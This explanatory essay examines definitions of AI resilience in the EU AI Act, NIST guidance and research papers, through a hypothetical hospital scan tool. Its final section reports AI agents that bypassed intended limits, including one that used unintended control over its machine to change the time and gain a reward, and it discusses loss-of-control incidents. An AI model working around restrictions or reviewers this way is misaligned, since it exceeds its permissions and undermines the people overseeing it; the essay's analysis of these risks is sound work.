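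*Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The word "resilient" appears in two later paragraphs, where it helps explain robustness and then cybersecurity.

Article 15(4) requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, especially those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organizational measures to achieve this, which may include redundancy such as "backup or fail-safe plans". A backup server keeps the scan tool running, whereas a fail-safe may switch it off.

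The same paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after deployment. For example, if a lender's model wrongly refuses people who work night shifts, those applicants produce no repayment records, so the model keeps learning from data that cannot correct its mistake.

Article 15(5) requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An attacker might plant false examples in the training data or change a few pixels so that a model misreads an image. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

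Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, which explains the law's purpose but does not create duties, also applies resilience to a system's own behaviour. In the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, systems should be resilient "in relation to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from limitations in the system or its environment. A system should therefore withstand outside events and also be kept from causing harm itself. One suggested method is a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. A tool that stops in this way can be robust in the EU's sense, even though a bank supervisor might treat the stop as a disruption.

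Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act's robustness requirement concerns problems with accidental causes, while its cybersecurity requirement concerns those with deliberate causes. They match these requirements to two terms from machine-learning research. "Non-adversarial robustness" means coping with noisy or changing data, such as images from a new X-ray machine, and corresponds to robustness in the Act. "Adversarial robustness" means resisting manipulation, which the Act puts under cybersecurity.

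The drafting history of the EU's AI Act supports Nolte and colleagues' reading. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI put resilience against attacks under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 white paper still grouped resilience with robustness and accuracy. The European Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act. Recital 27 of the final law still describes resilience against attempts to alter a system as part of technical robustness, which Nolte and colleagues think is left over from the earlier approach.

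The division conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include accidents as well as attacks. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. If the broader definition applies, an accidental data error could fall under both cybersecurity and robustness. Nolte and colleagues warn that this may create regulatory ambiguity.

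The classification also affects what the provider has to do. Article 15(4) requires organizational measures, which could include training staff or assigning someone to check results, but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. This omission is strange because an alert radiologist may notice manipulated images as readily as a software filter. Organizations that use high-risk systems must take organizational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions, which partly fills the gap.

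### How much resilience, and how to measure it

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but it also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for errors is stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. The wording could also support the opposite conclusion, because "as resilient as possible" allows for the limits of what a provider can do, while "resilient" has no such qualification.

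Neither reading requires perfection. Providers must take into account the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act's risk management rules allow an acceptable level of remaining risk. The rules also require providers to keep reviewing that risk, so a level that was appropriate when a hospital bought its tool may not be later.

Measurement is harder because Article 15 applies to whole systems, while much machine-learning research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component and combine the results to assess the system. Those assessments could still miss connections between components. The software engineers at the New York meeting, for example, found that their monitoring tools depended on the same program that had failed. A provider would also need to test the components together.

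The choice of measure can also make a tool appear more or less robust. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered or unfamiliar data, and treat a small difference as a sign of robustness. Suppose the scan tool scores 1,000 images from the old scanner, 50 of them urgent. It finds 45 of the urgent images and wrongly marks 50 others as urgent. On 1,000 images from a new scanner, it finds only 25 of the 50 urgent images and again wrongly marks 50 others.

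| Measure | Old scanner | New scanner | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images classified correctly | 94.5% | 92.5% | 2 points |
| Urgent images found | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A supplier that reported only overall accuracy could call the tool robust, even though it now misses half the urgent cases. The Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but leaves the choice of metric largely to them.

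"Consistent" performance has no agreed measure either. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often use variance, which measures how widely results spread around their average, and suggest that low variance could count as consistency. But variance does not distinguish harmless fluctuation from steady decline. Suppose one tool finds 90% of urgent scans in January, then drops by half a percentage point each month to reach 84% the following January. The variance of its 13 monthly results is 3.5. A tool that alternates between 88% and 92% has a variance of about 4, so by this measure it would be less consistent than the tool that is getting worse. A hospital would also need to check whether performance is rising or falling, and set a minimum acceptable level.

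The period over which performance must be consistent is unclear too. Article 15 uses the term "lifecycle", while other parts of the Act use "lifetime". Nolte and colleagues explain that "lifetime" could mean the years a system is in use, while "lifecycle" could also include its design and development. They acknowledge that the law is too new for there to be data on how these ambiguities affect providers.

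### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to a different group of products, the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many kinds of task and be built into many systems. The Act gives extra duties to providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

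These providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and test their models against simulated attacks. Recital 115 lists threats including model theft, unauthorized releases, accidental leaks and ways around a model's safety measures. Because the list includes accidental leaks, the Act treats some accidents as cybersecurity problems, which complicates the division between accidents and attacks.

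Nolte and colleagues consider that "adequate" may set a lower standard than the "appropriate" cybersecurity required of high-risk systems, but point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use the same word for both terms.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but one paper found no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. A model company therefore has no explicit duty under Article 55 to keep answers accurate when the data change. If another company builds a high-risk system on the model, that company is responsible for meeting Article 15, even though it may have little control over the model.

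### Delayed dates and unfinished standards

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models came into force before Article 15. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed the new dates in December:

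| High-risk AI systems | Examples | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged, so providers have more time to comply but no clearer definition of resilience.

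Harmonized standards are supposed to provide the clarification. These are detailed technical specifications that the Commission accepts as a way of meeting the law. Providers don't have to follow them, but those that do are presumed to comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, including separate ones for robustness and cybersecurity.

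The standards' lateness was one official reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* still described the extra time as a chance to finalize the necessary standards. But the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, providers will have to decide for themselves what "consistent" and "as resilient as possible" require.

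In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Even someone who supports those demands could agree that a delay is useful only if it leads to standards that providers can apply.

### A scan tool whose patients grow older

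NIST warns that the data behind AI systems can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, in ways that are hard to understand. A slow change is a good test of the definitions of resilience because it involves no outage, attack or single moment of failure.

Suppose several retirement homes open near the invented hospital. Its scan tool finds 92% of urgent scans from patients under 80, but only 72% from older patients, whose images are harder to interpret. Over a year, the older group's share of urgent scans rises from 10% to 40%. The share of all urgent scans that the tool finds falls from 90% to 84%. Its accuracy has stayed the same for both age groups, and the model has not changed. Here is what each text would require:

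| Text | What it would require | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: withstand or maintain functions | The tool keeps finding about 90% of urgent scans | How large a drop is acceptable |
| NIST: degrade safely | The tool warns staff, perhaps returning to order of arrival | When the ranking is bad enough to do this |
| NIST: return to normal function | The supplier restores the tool to about 90% | What counts as the adverse event, and how soon recovery must follow |
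| Article 15(1) | The tool performs consistently | Whether a fall of six points is inconsistent |
| Article 15(4) | The supplier takes technical and organizational measures | Whether older patients are an "error, fault or inconsistency" |
| Article 15(5) | Nothing, unless an attacker caused the change | How the supplier would know |
| Recital 75 | The tool might stop or hand over to staff outside set boundaries | Where to set the boundaries |
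| Article 55 | Nothing about accuracy, even if the tool uses a general-purpose model | Whether the model company has any other duty to help |

Article 15(4) probably applies, because the older patients create a mismatch between the cases the tool handles well and those it now receives, even though they are not a fault. Nolte and colleagues treat changes in data as a robustness problem, and Recital 75 includes "unexpected situations" among the conditions a system should handle. The paragraph's special rule on feedback loops would not apply, because this tool does not learn from new scans. A feedback loop could still arise if the tool's rankings influenced which patients doctors sent for scanning, and Nolte and colleagues think the general requirement of consistent performance might cover it.

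Somebody has to notice the change, whichever definition of resilience the supplier uses. NIST recommends ongoing testing or monitoring, and human intervention where an AI system cannot detect its own errors. This is the framework's most useful advice for the hospital, but it appears under "valid and reliable", not "secure and resilient".

The Act's rules on accuracy may help more than its references to resilience. If the supplier has declared that the tool finds 90% of urgent scans, the hospital can compare this with its own results. The Act also requires technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. With separate figures for older and younger patients, the supplier could have used the changing mix of ages to predict that the share of urgent scans found would fall to 84%, before the radiologists missed anyone.

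The hospital might also misjudge the cause. An outside clinic could gradually alter its image files so that its own patients appear more urgent, pushing other urgent patients down the list. The hospital could see a similar decline, but the cause would be deliberate and Article 15(5) could apply. Regular checks against the radiologists' judgement would help reveal either problem, so the hospital should run them without waiting to learn which paragraph applies.

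Article 15 may not apply to a tool already in use. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. If a private hospital's tool were on the market before August 2028, it would not come under the Act just because the hospital's patients were getting older, since the tool's design would be the same. Retraining the model for older patients might count as a significant change, and if it did, the supplier would take on the Act's duties.

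## Model, team, company or society: whose resilience is meant

The EU AI Act and NIST's framework use "resilience" to describe AI systems, but "AI resilience" can also refer to people, companies or whole countries. The invented hospital might use the term for three projects. Engineers work on the resilience of an AI system when they check that the scan tool keeps working after the scanners change. Analysts work on resilience achieved with AI when they use a model to predict which nights will overwhelm the emergency department. Staff work on resilience to AI's effects when they learn to recognize fraudulent emails that criminals wrote with AI. Success in one project is little evidence of success in the other two.

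### Three relations between AI and resilience

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI that withstands known attacks and recovers from unforeseen ones. This is an example of the resilience of an AI system, because the AI is both what is disturbed and what has to recover.

*Beyond Traditional SMS* (Abbott, 2019), where SMS stands for "safety management system", gives an early example of using AI to achieve resilience. Abbott, a safety consultant and former US Federal Aviation Administration inspector, argued that air traffic control is too complex for anyone to identify all its hazards in advance, so organizations should also develop Hollnagel's four potentials. They still filled in tools such as the Resilience Analysis Grid mostly by hand, although US aviation databases already held many written safety reports. Abbott proposed using a deep neural network to sort these reports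 by meaning. This might reveal, for instance, that controllers at several airports had described the same radio problem in different words.

Abbott built no such network, so the paper shows only that the idea is plausible. Such a network would probably help most with monitoring and learning, because controllers who know about the radio problem still need the time, equipment and authority to respond to it.

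*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the researchers who developed the idea of societal adaptation to AI, defines AI resilience as "our ability to adapt to changes brought about by deploying advanced AI systems". Its main analogy is road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, because of speed limits, safety campaigns, changing attitudes to drink-driving, seat belts and airbags. Seat belts and airbags are changes to the car, so the analogy supports making AI systems safer as well as adapting to them.

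A single tool can involve all three relations. A bank's fraud model may catch scams that criminals wrote with AI, so the bank uses AI to become more resilient to AI's effects. If the bank then dismisses the staff who checked transfers, it depends more on the resilience of the model itself.

### Whose resilience?

Each relation also leaves open whose resilience is at stake. Suppose a supplier sends a faulty update to the scan tool in every hospital in a region. People could judge the response at four levels:

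| Level | What they want to protect | Who or what adapts | A resilient result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Correct rankings | The tool, or the supplier's engineers | The tool detects the fault and returns to an earlier version |
| People | Radiologists' judgement | The radiologists and their colleagues | They notice the odd rankings and stop relying on them |
| Organization | Timely diagnosis at one hospital | Managers and departments | The hospital finds extra staff to sort the queue by hand |
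| Society | Access to urgent care across the region | Hospitals, regulators and the government | Hospitals warn one another and share patients |

One level can be resilient when another is not. The tool might recover by itself within minutes at a hospital whose radiologists had noticed nothing and would have followed the false ranking all night had it persisted.

### A model that recovers

Sun and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, want AI safety to work like an immune system, which keeps learning from the threats it meets. They divide safety into resistance, the ability to withstand known threats, and resilience, the ability to recover, adapt and improve after unforeseen ones. They take these ideas from ecology and cite Holling, but their "resistance" is close to what Woods calls robustness.

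One design combines a fast model, which filters requests and answers, with a slower, more capable model, which writes the answers and reasons about difficult cases. A simulated attacker keeps trying to provoke unsafe behaviour, and a verifier checks the results. When an attack succeeds, the fast model gets a quick patch, while the slow model learns more general lessons through further training. New attacks from real use also feed into the simulation.

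If the system still crosses a "red line", a reset mechanism halts it. The mechanism uses trusted earlier versions to identify what failed, revises the definition of safe behaviour, and rebuilds the system to meet the new definition.

Sun and colleagues support the design with a short mathematical argument. Let Aₜ be the system after t updates, and let M be the set of conditions under which it counts as safe. They make two assumptions:

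- The starting version is safe: A₀ ∈ M.
- For any safe version there is an update process, C, that produces another safe version: if Aₜ ∈ M, then Aₜ₊₁ = C(Aₜ) ∈ M.

Every later version is then safe by induction. The proof is valid, but nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the second assumption. If each update had a 99% chance of preserving safety, independently of the others, the chance that 100 updates all did so would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sun and colleagues include the reset because they also expect systems to meet events that their safeguards can't handle. Whenever a system needs a reset, the second assumption has failed or the definition of "safe" was wrong.

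*R2AI* is a position paper with no experiments, so nobody can yet say how often the updates would preserve safety. Its standard also differs from a bank supervisor's. Sun and colleagues want to protect safe behaviour, so a reset that took the scan tool offline for a week could count as a success, even if the hospital had no other way to rank its scans.

### People and the organizations they work for

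*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) focuses on the people who use AI. It defines human resilience as the capacity to adapt to disruption and restore effective functioning while preserving core purposes and values. One concern is that AI enters workplaces faster than organizations can revise how they work. The paper's main goal is to keep people in control of important decisions.

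They divide this capacity into three parts. Psychological resilience is a person's ability to stay focused on the task under stress. Social resilience comes from having colleagues who can help that person or disagree with them. Organizational resilience is the organization's ability to learn and recover from the problems people report.

A radiologist could practise the psychological part by judging a scan before she sees the tool's score, then explaining any change of mind. Liu and colleagues suggest including some plausible but wrong recommendations in such exercises, so that people learn when to check more carefully. They also recommend occasional tasks without AI, which can reveal whether less experienced staff are learning from the tool or losing skills while using it.

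They advise teams to check where help comes from. If every difficult scan goes to the same specialist, the team may seem well coordinated but struggle when she is on holiday. The organization has to give someone the authority to pause the tool, since noticing a fault achieves little if nobody is allowed to act on it.

These are sensible precautions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with AI have mostly measured performance and reliance on advice, not resilience itself.

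An organization's resilience can also come at the expense of its people. Radiologists who work through the night may keep the hospital's delays short but be less able to cope with the next emergency. A company may survive competition from a rival's cheap AI service by replacing half its contact centre staff with a chatbot, leaving those employees to rely on savings, retraining or unemployment insurance. The FCA's rules set limits on harm to a firm's customers and to markets, but they do not protect the firm's employees in this way.

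### How a society adapts to AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites a definition of societal resilience as the ability of social groups or communities to cope with external stresses and disturbances. It also notes that the term is controversial. "Coping" could mean almost anything from preventing a harm to living with it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea more precise by describing a chain of five steps that leads to harm: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests intervenes at the first step, and limiting who can use it intervenes at the second. Adaptation aims to reduce the harm from a capability that has already been developed and spread.

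A society can reduce the harm from dangerous uses of AI through avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues apply this to targeted fraudulent emails that try to obtain a company's secrets. The company could avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It could defend itself by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. As a remedy, it could plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief cannot tell which to trust.

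Suppose criminals send 100,000 such emails to the public, 1% succeed, and each victim loses £1,000, for a total loss of £1 million. If avoidance halves the number of emails, defence halves the success rate, and remedies recover half of each loss, the total falls to £125,000. A new model that lets criminals send ten times as many emails would then raise it to £1.25 million, more than the original loss.

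Society therefore has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to perform a cycle of identifying and assessing risks, finding and assessing possible responses, and then carrying them out and measuring whether they work. On this view, a law against a new kind of scam is an adaptation, while resilience is the ability to notice the scam, pass a suitable law, enforce it and change it if it fails. This definition is close to Woods's sustained adaptability. The process can be very slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

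The scheme is less convincing when the harm is a loss of control. One suggested remedy for a world that relies too heavily on AI decision-makers is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against companies. That works only while the agencies still have the power and understanding to do it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience more broadly, as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. For example, companies can help society resist a biological attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes dangerous material harder to obtain. Quarantines help absorb the shock, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics help with recovery, and society can adapt by strengthening international rules.

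The report's glossary leaves "resist" out of its definition of resilience. Under that definition, DNA screening may not count as resilience, since it works before any shock occurs. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme would include it, as avoidance. A government adding up its spending on resilience would get different totals depending on which definition it used.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well most of these measures work against AI-related harms. Their examples come from older risks that did not involve AI. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. They also expect individual organizations to invest too little in these measures, because many others share the benefits. A hospital that publicly reports a new kind of attack helps every other hospital, but it alone bears the expense and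 embarrassment.

By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had added societal resilience to the three research areas in the previous year's edition: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing for more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The new edition added this area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It covers monitoring how people use AI, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The agreement shows what the contributors want researchers to study, but it doesn't show that they know which measures work.

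### Surviving the emergency response

A hospital that disconnects its computers to stop a cyberattack has to treat patients without them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Gruetzemacher considers the same problem for a whole society. The paper is about incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses by how much they would disrupt. The mildest isolate a single system or data centre. More disruptive ones shut down networks and groups of data centres. The most extreme cut off electricity and halt industrial production, and could harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine.

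He uses "resilience" for two kinds of preparation. The first is meant to ensure that people can always regain control. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, and power stations could have physical switches that no hacker could bypass. The second is meant to help society survive its own emergency measures, through reserves of food and medicine and backup power. Leaders will be more willing to order a needed shutdown if they know that people can live through it.

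Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure should be used only when the threatened damage is at least roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. If an uncontrolled system threatens £50 billion of damage, and shutting down the network would stop it but cost £80 billion, leaders should look for another response. If better reserves cut the cost of the shutdown to £30 billion, the shutdown becomes worthwhile.

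Now suppose the alarm has a 50% chance of being false. The shutdown would prevent an expected £25 billion of damage, so it would not be worth even the lower cost. Cheaper shutdowns could tempt leaders to act on weak evidence, so it is important to know how reliable the alarm is. Gruetzemacher calls for very high confidence before the most extreme measures, but leaves detection and verification outside his framework.

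Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, and that it could deter an AI system from attempting to take control. The deterrence claim is speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances and hold back. The political claim is also open to doubt, since he writes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe but no state has acted on their findings.

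### Restricting access or building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they oppose relying on "nonproliferation", policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful models. Such limits become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper, and they concentrate AI in a few companies, which makes society more vulnerable if one of them fails or misuses its power.

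Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against email fraud in email filters and banks rather than in the model. A model cannot easily distinguish an accountant from a fraudster when either asks for a polite email about an unpaid invoice. An email filter can detect that the same message went to 10,000 strangers, and a bank can detect that the payment is going to a new account.

Bernardi and colleagues give evidence for part of this case. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also point out that restricting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists as well as terrorists.

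However, some harms may not leave enough time to adapt. If the number of people with a new disease doubles every three days, a government that takes 30 days to respond faces about 1,000 times as many cases as on the first day. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour adaptation, concede that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Casper and Mindermann write that once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the risks spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

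Using AI for defence may not close the gap. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google AI agent that reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025, but similar tools can help attackers find flaws. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI could increase it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time restrictions can give defenders and what defenders would do with it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models. Suppose a new restricted model can find weaknesses in hospital software, defenders get access to it at once, and they need six months to fix what it finds. If criminals get an equally capable open model after three months, hospitals are exposed for three months. If it takes 12 months, the fixes are finished six months before criminals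 get the model. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing powerful models in stages. But a delay helps only if defenders can use the model in the meantime, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about concentrating access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for harms such as fraud, which usually come as many small losses, so defenders can learn from the early ones. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because the first one could kill millions. Some measures should appeal to both sides. For example, screening DNA orders restricts access to dangerous material but not to AI.

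### Resilient societies and unsafe bridges

A country that can rebuild a collapsed highway bridge is resilient to bridge collapses. Ale, Hartford and Slater, in *Variability* (2019), ask whether society should therefore regard a significant chance of collapse as safe enough. They answer that a failure society survives may still be fatal for a person, a group or a company.

Suppose a country has 200 bridges, one collapses each year, and rebuilding it takes a year. At any time, 99.5% of the bridges are open, and most drivers only need to make a detour. The country copes very well by a measure of traffic, which excludes the people who were on each bridge when it collapsed.

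A society can be resilient to harmful uses of AI while individuals still suffer from them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that high-school students have used open-source AI to humiliate women and girls with deepfakes made without their consent. If a country responded with new laws, better detection and help for victims, and the number of cases fell, that would be evidence of societal resilience. But a girl whose whole school had seen such images of her would still have been harmed.

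Bernardi and colleagues measure success by the reduction in expected harm to society, but this total also does not show how the harm is distributed. A fraud that takes £100 from each of 1,000 people causes the same financial loss as one that takes £100,000 from a single pensioner. Compensation can make up for some financial losses, but not for a death.

A defender of societal resilience could reply that Bengio and colleagues include resisting shocks in their definition, so a country that builds weak bridges is not fully resilient. This answers part of the objection, but a country can improve its resistance overall and still leave some people exposed. For example, if its email filters work well only in the majority language, fraud may fall sharply while people who speak other languages remain easy targets.

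Resilient parts also don't guarantee a resilient whole. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Likewise, fallbacks that protect each bank may not protect the banking system if those fallbacks all rely on the same supplier.

Evidence from one level can still support a claim about another if someone has tested the connection between them. If drills show that radiologists notice a false ranking within minutes and can then sort the queue in time, that is evidence that the hospital can cope with a faulty tool. The connection between society's resilience and an individual's safety also needs testing. Ale and colleagues warn that confidence in people's ability to cope can weaken efforts at prevention. For example, a regulator might accept a poorly tested scan tool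 because neighbouring hospitals could take patients if it failed. Those hospitals could help after someone discovered the failure, but they wouldn't help a patient whose urgent scan the tool had already put at the bottom of the list.

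## When adapting or recovering makes an AI system less safe

When the scan tool fails in the invented hospital, the radiologists adapt. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, can now do some of this themselves, since they often try another approach when the first one fails. This ability does not necessarily make a system more resilient or safer.

### The argument and its missing premise

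The argument runs as follows:

1. Adaptive capacity makes systems safer.
2. AI agents have adaptive capacity.
3. Therefore, giving AI agents more adaptive capacity makes AI safer.

The second premise is true of the best current agents. The problem is with the first, which researchers drew from studies of nurses, pilots, fire crews and engineers. The nurse who cannot scan a creased wristband wants the right patient to get the right tablets, and so do her managers and the patient. She can usually tell when a shortcut is dangerous. Her colleagues can ask her to explain it, and she may lose her job if it harms someone. These conditions, as well as her skill, make her improvisation useful.

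Adapting helps less when the conditions weaken. The wards that marked every scan request "urgent" were each adapting sensibly to a slow queue, but together they made it harder to find the patients who could not wait.

Adaptive capacity makes a system safer when whoever adapts shares the system's safety goals and is accountable for the results. An argument that adaptive AI agents make a system safer must therefore also show that they meet both conditions, and their ability to adapt is not evidence that they do. An agent with a badly chosen goal becomes more dangerous as it finds more ways to reach that goal.

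### Trapp's reply: adapt within a safety limit

Mario Trapp, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Germany, includes safety in his definition of resilience. In Fraunhofer IKS's *The story of resilience, Part 1* (2022), he defined it as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts", a definition he repeated in later slides (Trapp, 2025). He argued that engineers cannot predict every situation a driverless car will meet, so the car has to adapt its behaviour, much as an ant colony does when it moves to a new habitat.

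Suppose a driverless shuttle carries patients between the hospital's buildings, and fog comes down.

| Choice | Trips per hour | Serious accidents per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 20 | 8 |
| Half speed | 12 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

If the hospital accepts at most three serious accidents per million trips, then under Trapp's definition the shuttle would run at half speed, the most useful choice within the limit. A shuttle that traded safety against usefulness might choose differently. If it scored each speed as trips per hour minus accidents per million trips, normal speed would score 12 and half speed 10.

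Ordinary self-adaptive software meets only half of the definition. In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3*, Trapp equated such software with "optimizing utility in uncertain contexts", and in *Part 4* (2023) he presented safety as the missing part. He also warned that many systems already adapt in ways their designers never made explicit, for instance because a neural network learned to adapt during training. He considered such hidden adaptation impossible to control.

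Trapp opposed using machine learning to decide how a system should adapt, partly because the neural networks of 2022 could not understand the system, its goals and its context. That reason is weaker now, since agents in 2026 can work out a great deal about their surroundings. His warning about hidden adaptation is more relevant than before, because an agent's readiness to try another approach comes from training rather than from a written rule that an engineer could inspect.

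His definition puts safety first, but a system can stay within a safety limit only if it can estimate the risk. The shuttle's accident figures are reliable only if engineers tested it in similar fog. In a situation nobody foresaw, the figures may be wrong just when the shuttle needs them. Checking them also takes resources, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Flexilience* acknowledges that safety, performance and reliability compete for the same resources.

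### Stopping or continuing to serve

A system that stops because it cannot tell whether it is still safe may still be dangerous. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act suggests a mechanism for stopping in this situation, but Trapp describes safety as a property of a system and its environment together, so the danger depends partly on where the system stops. A shuttle that stops in a car park is harmless, but a patient could die if it stopped across the ambulance entrance.

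Whether a system should stop or keep running depends on how each option would affect people. Stopping the scan tool is better than showing a false ranking as long as the radiologists can work without it. If the hospital has dismissed everyone who could run the queue by hand, stopping could do more harm than continuing with a slightly inaccurate ranking. A bank's impact tolerance limits how long it can stop a service, but the bank still has to compare the harm from late payments with the harm from wrong ones.

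Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the model's extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers. When a check interrupts a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but the task stops if a customer is reaching the model through their own software.

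Suppose the hospital's agent is moving patient records to a new server when a check stops it. If it has already shut down the old server, doctors may have no records. To avoid this, the hospital can have the agent keep the old server running until staff confirm that the new one works. The agent can then stop at any stage without cutting off the doctors, although the hospital has to pay for two servers in the meantime.

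### An obstacle or a deliberate limit?

An agent that keeps working can also cause harm by bypassing a restriction that someone set on purpose. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to free storage space, and the system refuses to delete some old scans. The refusal may be a fault, or the hospital may be keeping those scans for an investigation into a patient's death. A staff member would probably ask. The agent may see the same error message in both cases, and if it treats every refusal as a fault and works around it, it will sometimes destroy evidence.

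Training can encourage this habit. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time, although the interface offered no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that it had more control over the machine than its designers intended, and used that control to change the time. It received a reward for completing the task. Such rewards make similar conduct more likely, which in Hollnagel's terms means the model learns the wrong lesson. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run for the model that later did most of the damage in July 2026.

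Long tasks make even a small tendency of this kind dangerous. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing a limit at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it does so at least once is about 2% over 20 steps and about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) over 2,000 steps. Real agents may do worse. OpenAI found that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working.

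OpenAI had also encountered this problem outside the July attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access to the model.

Persistence does not have to take this form. In one test in *Path to Astra*, a reviewer model denies an agent permission to take an action. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

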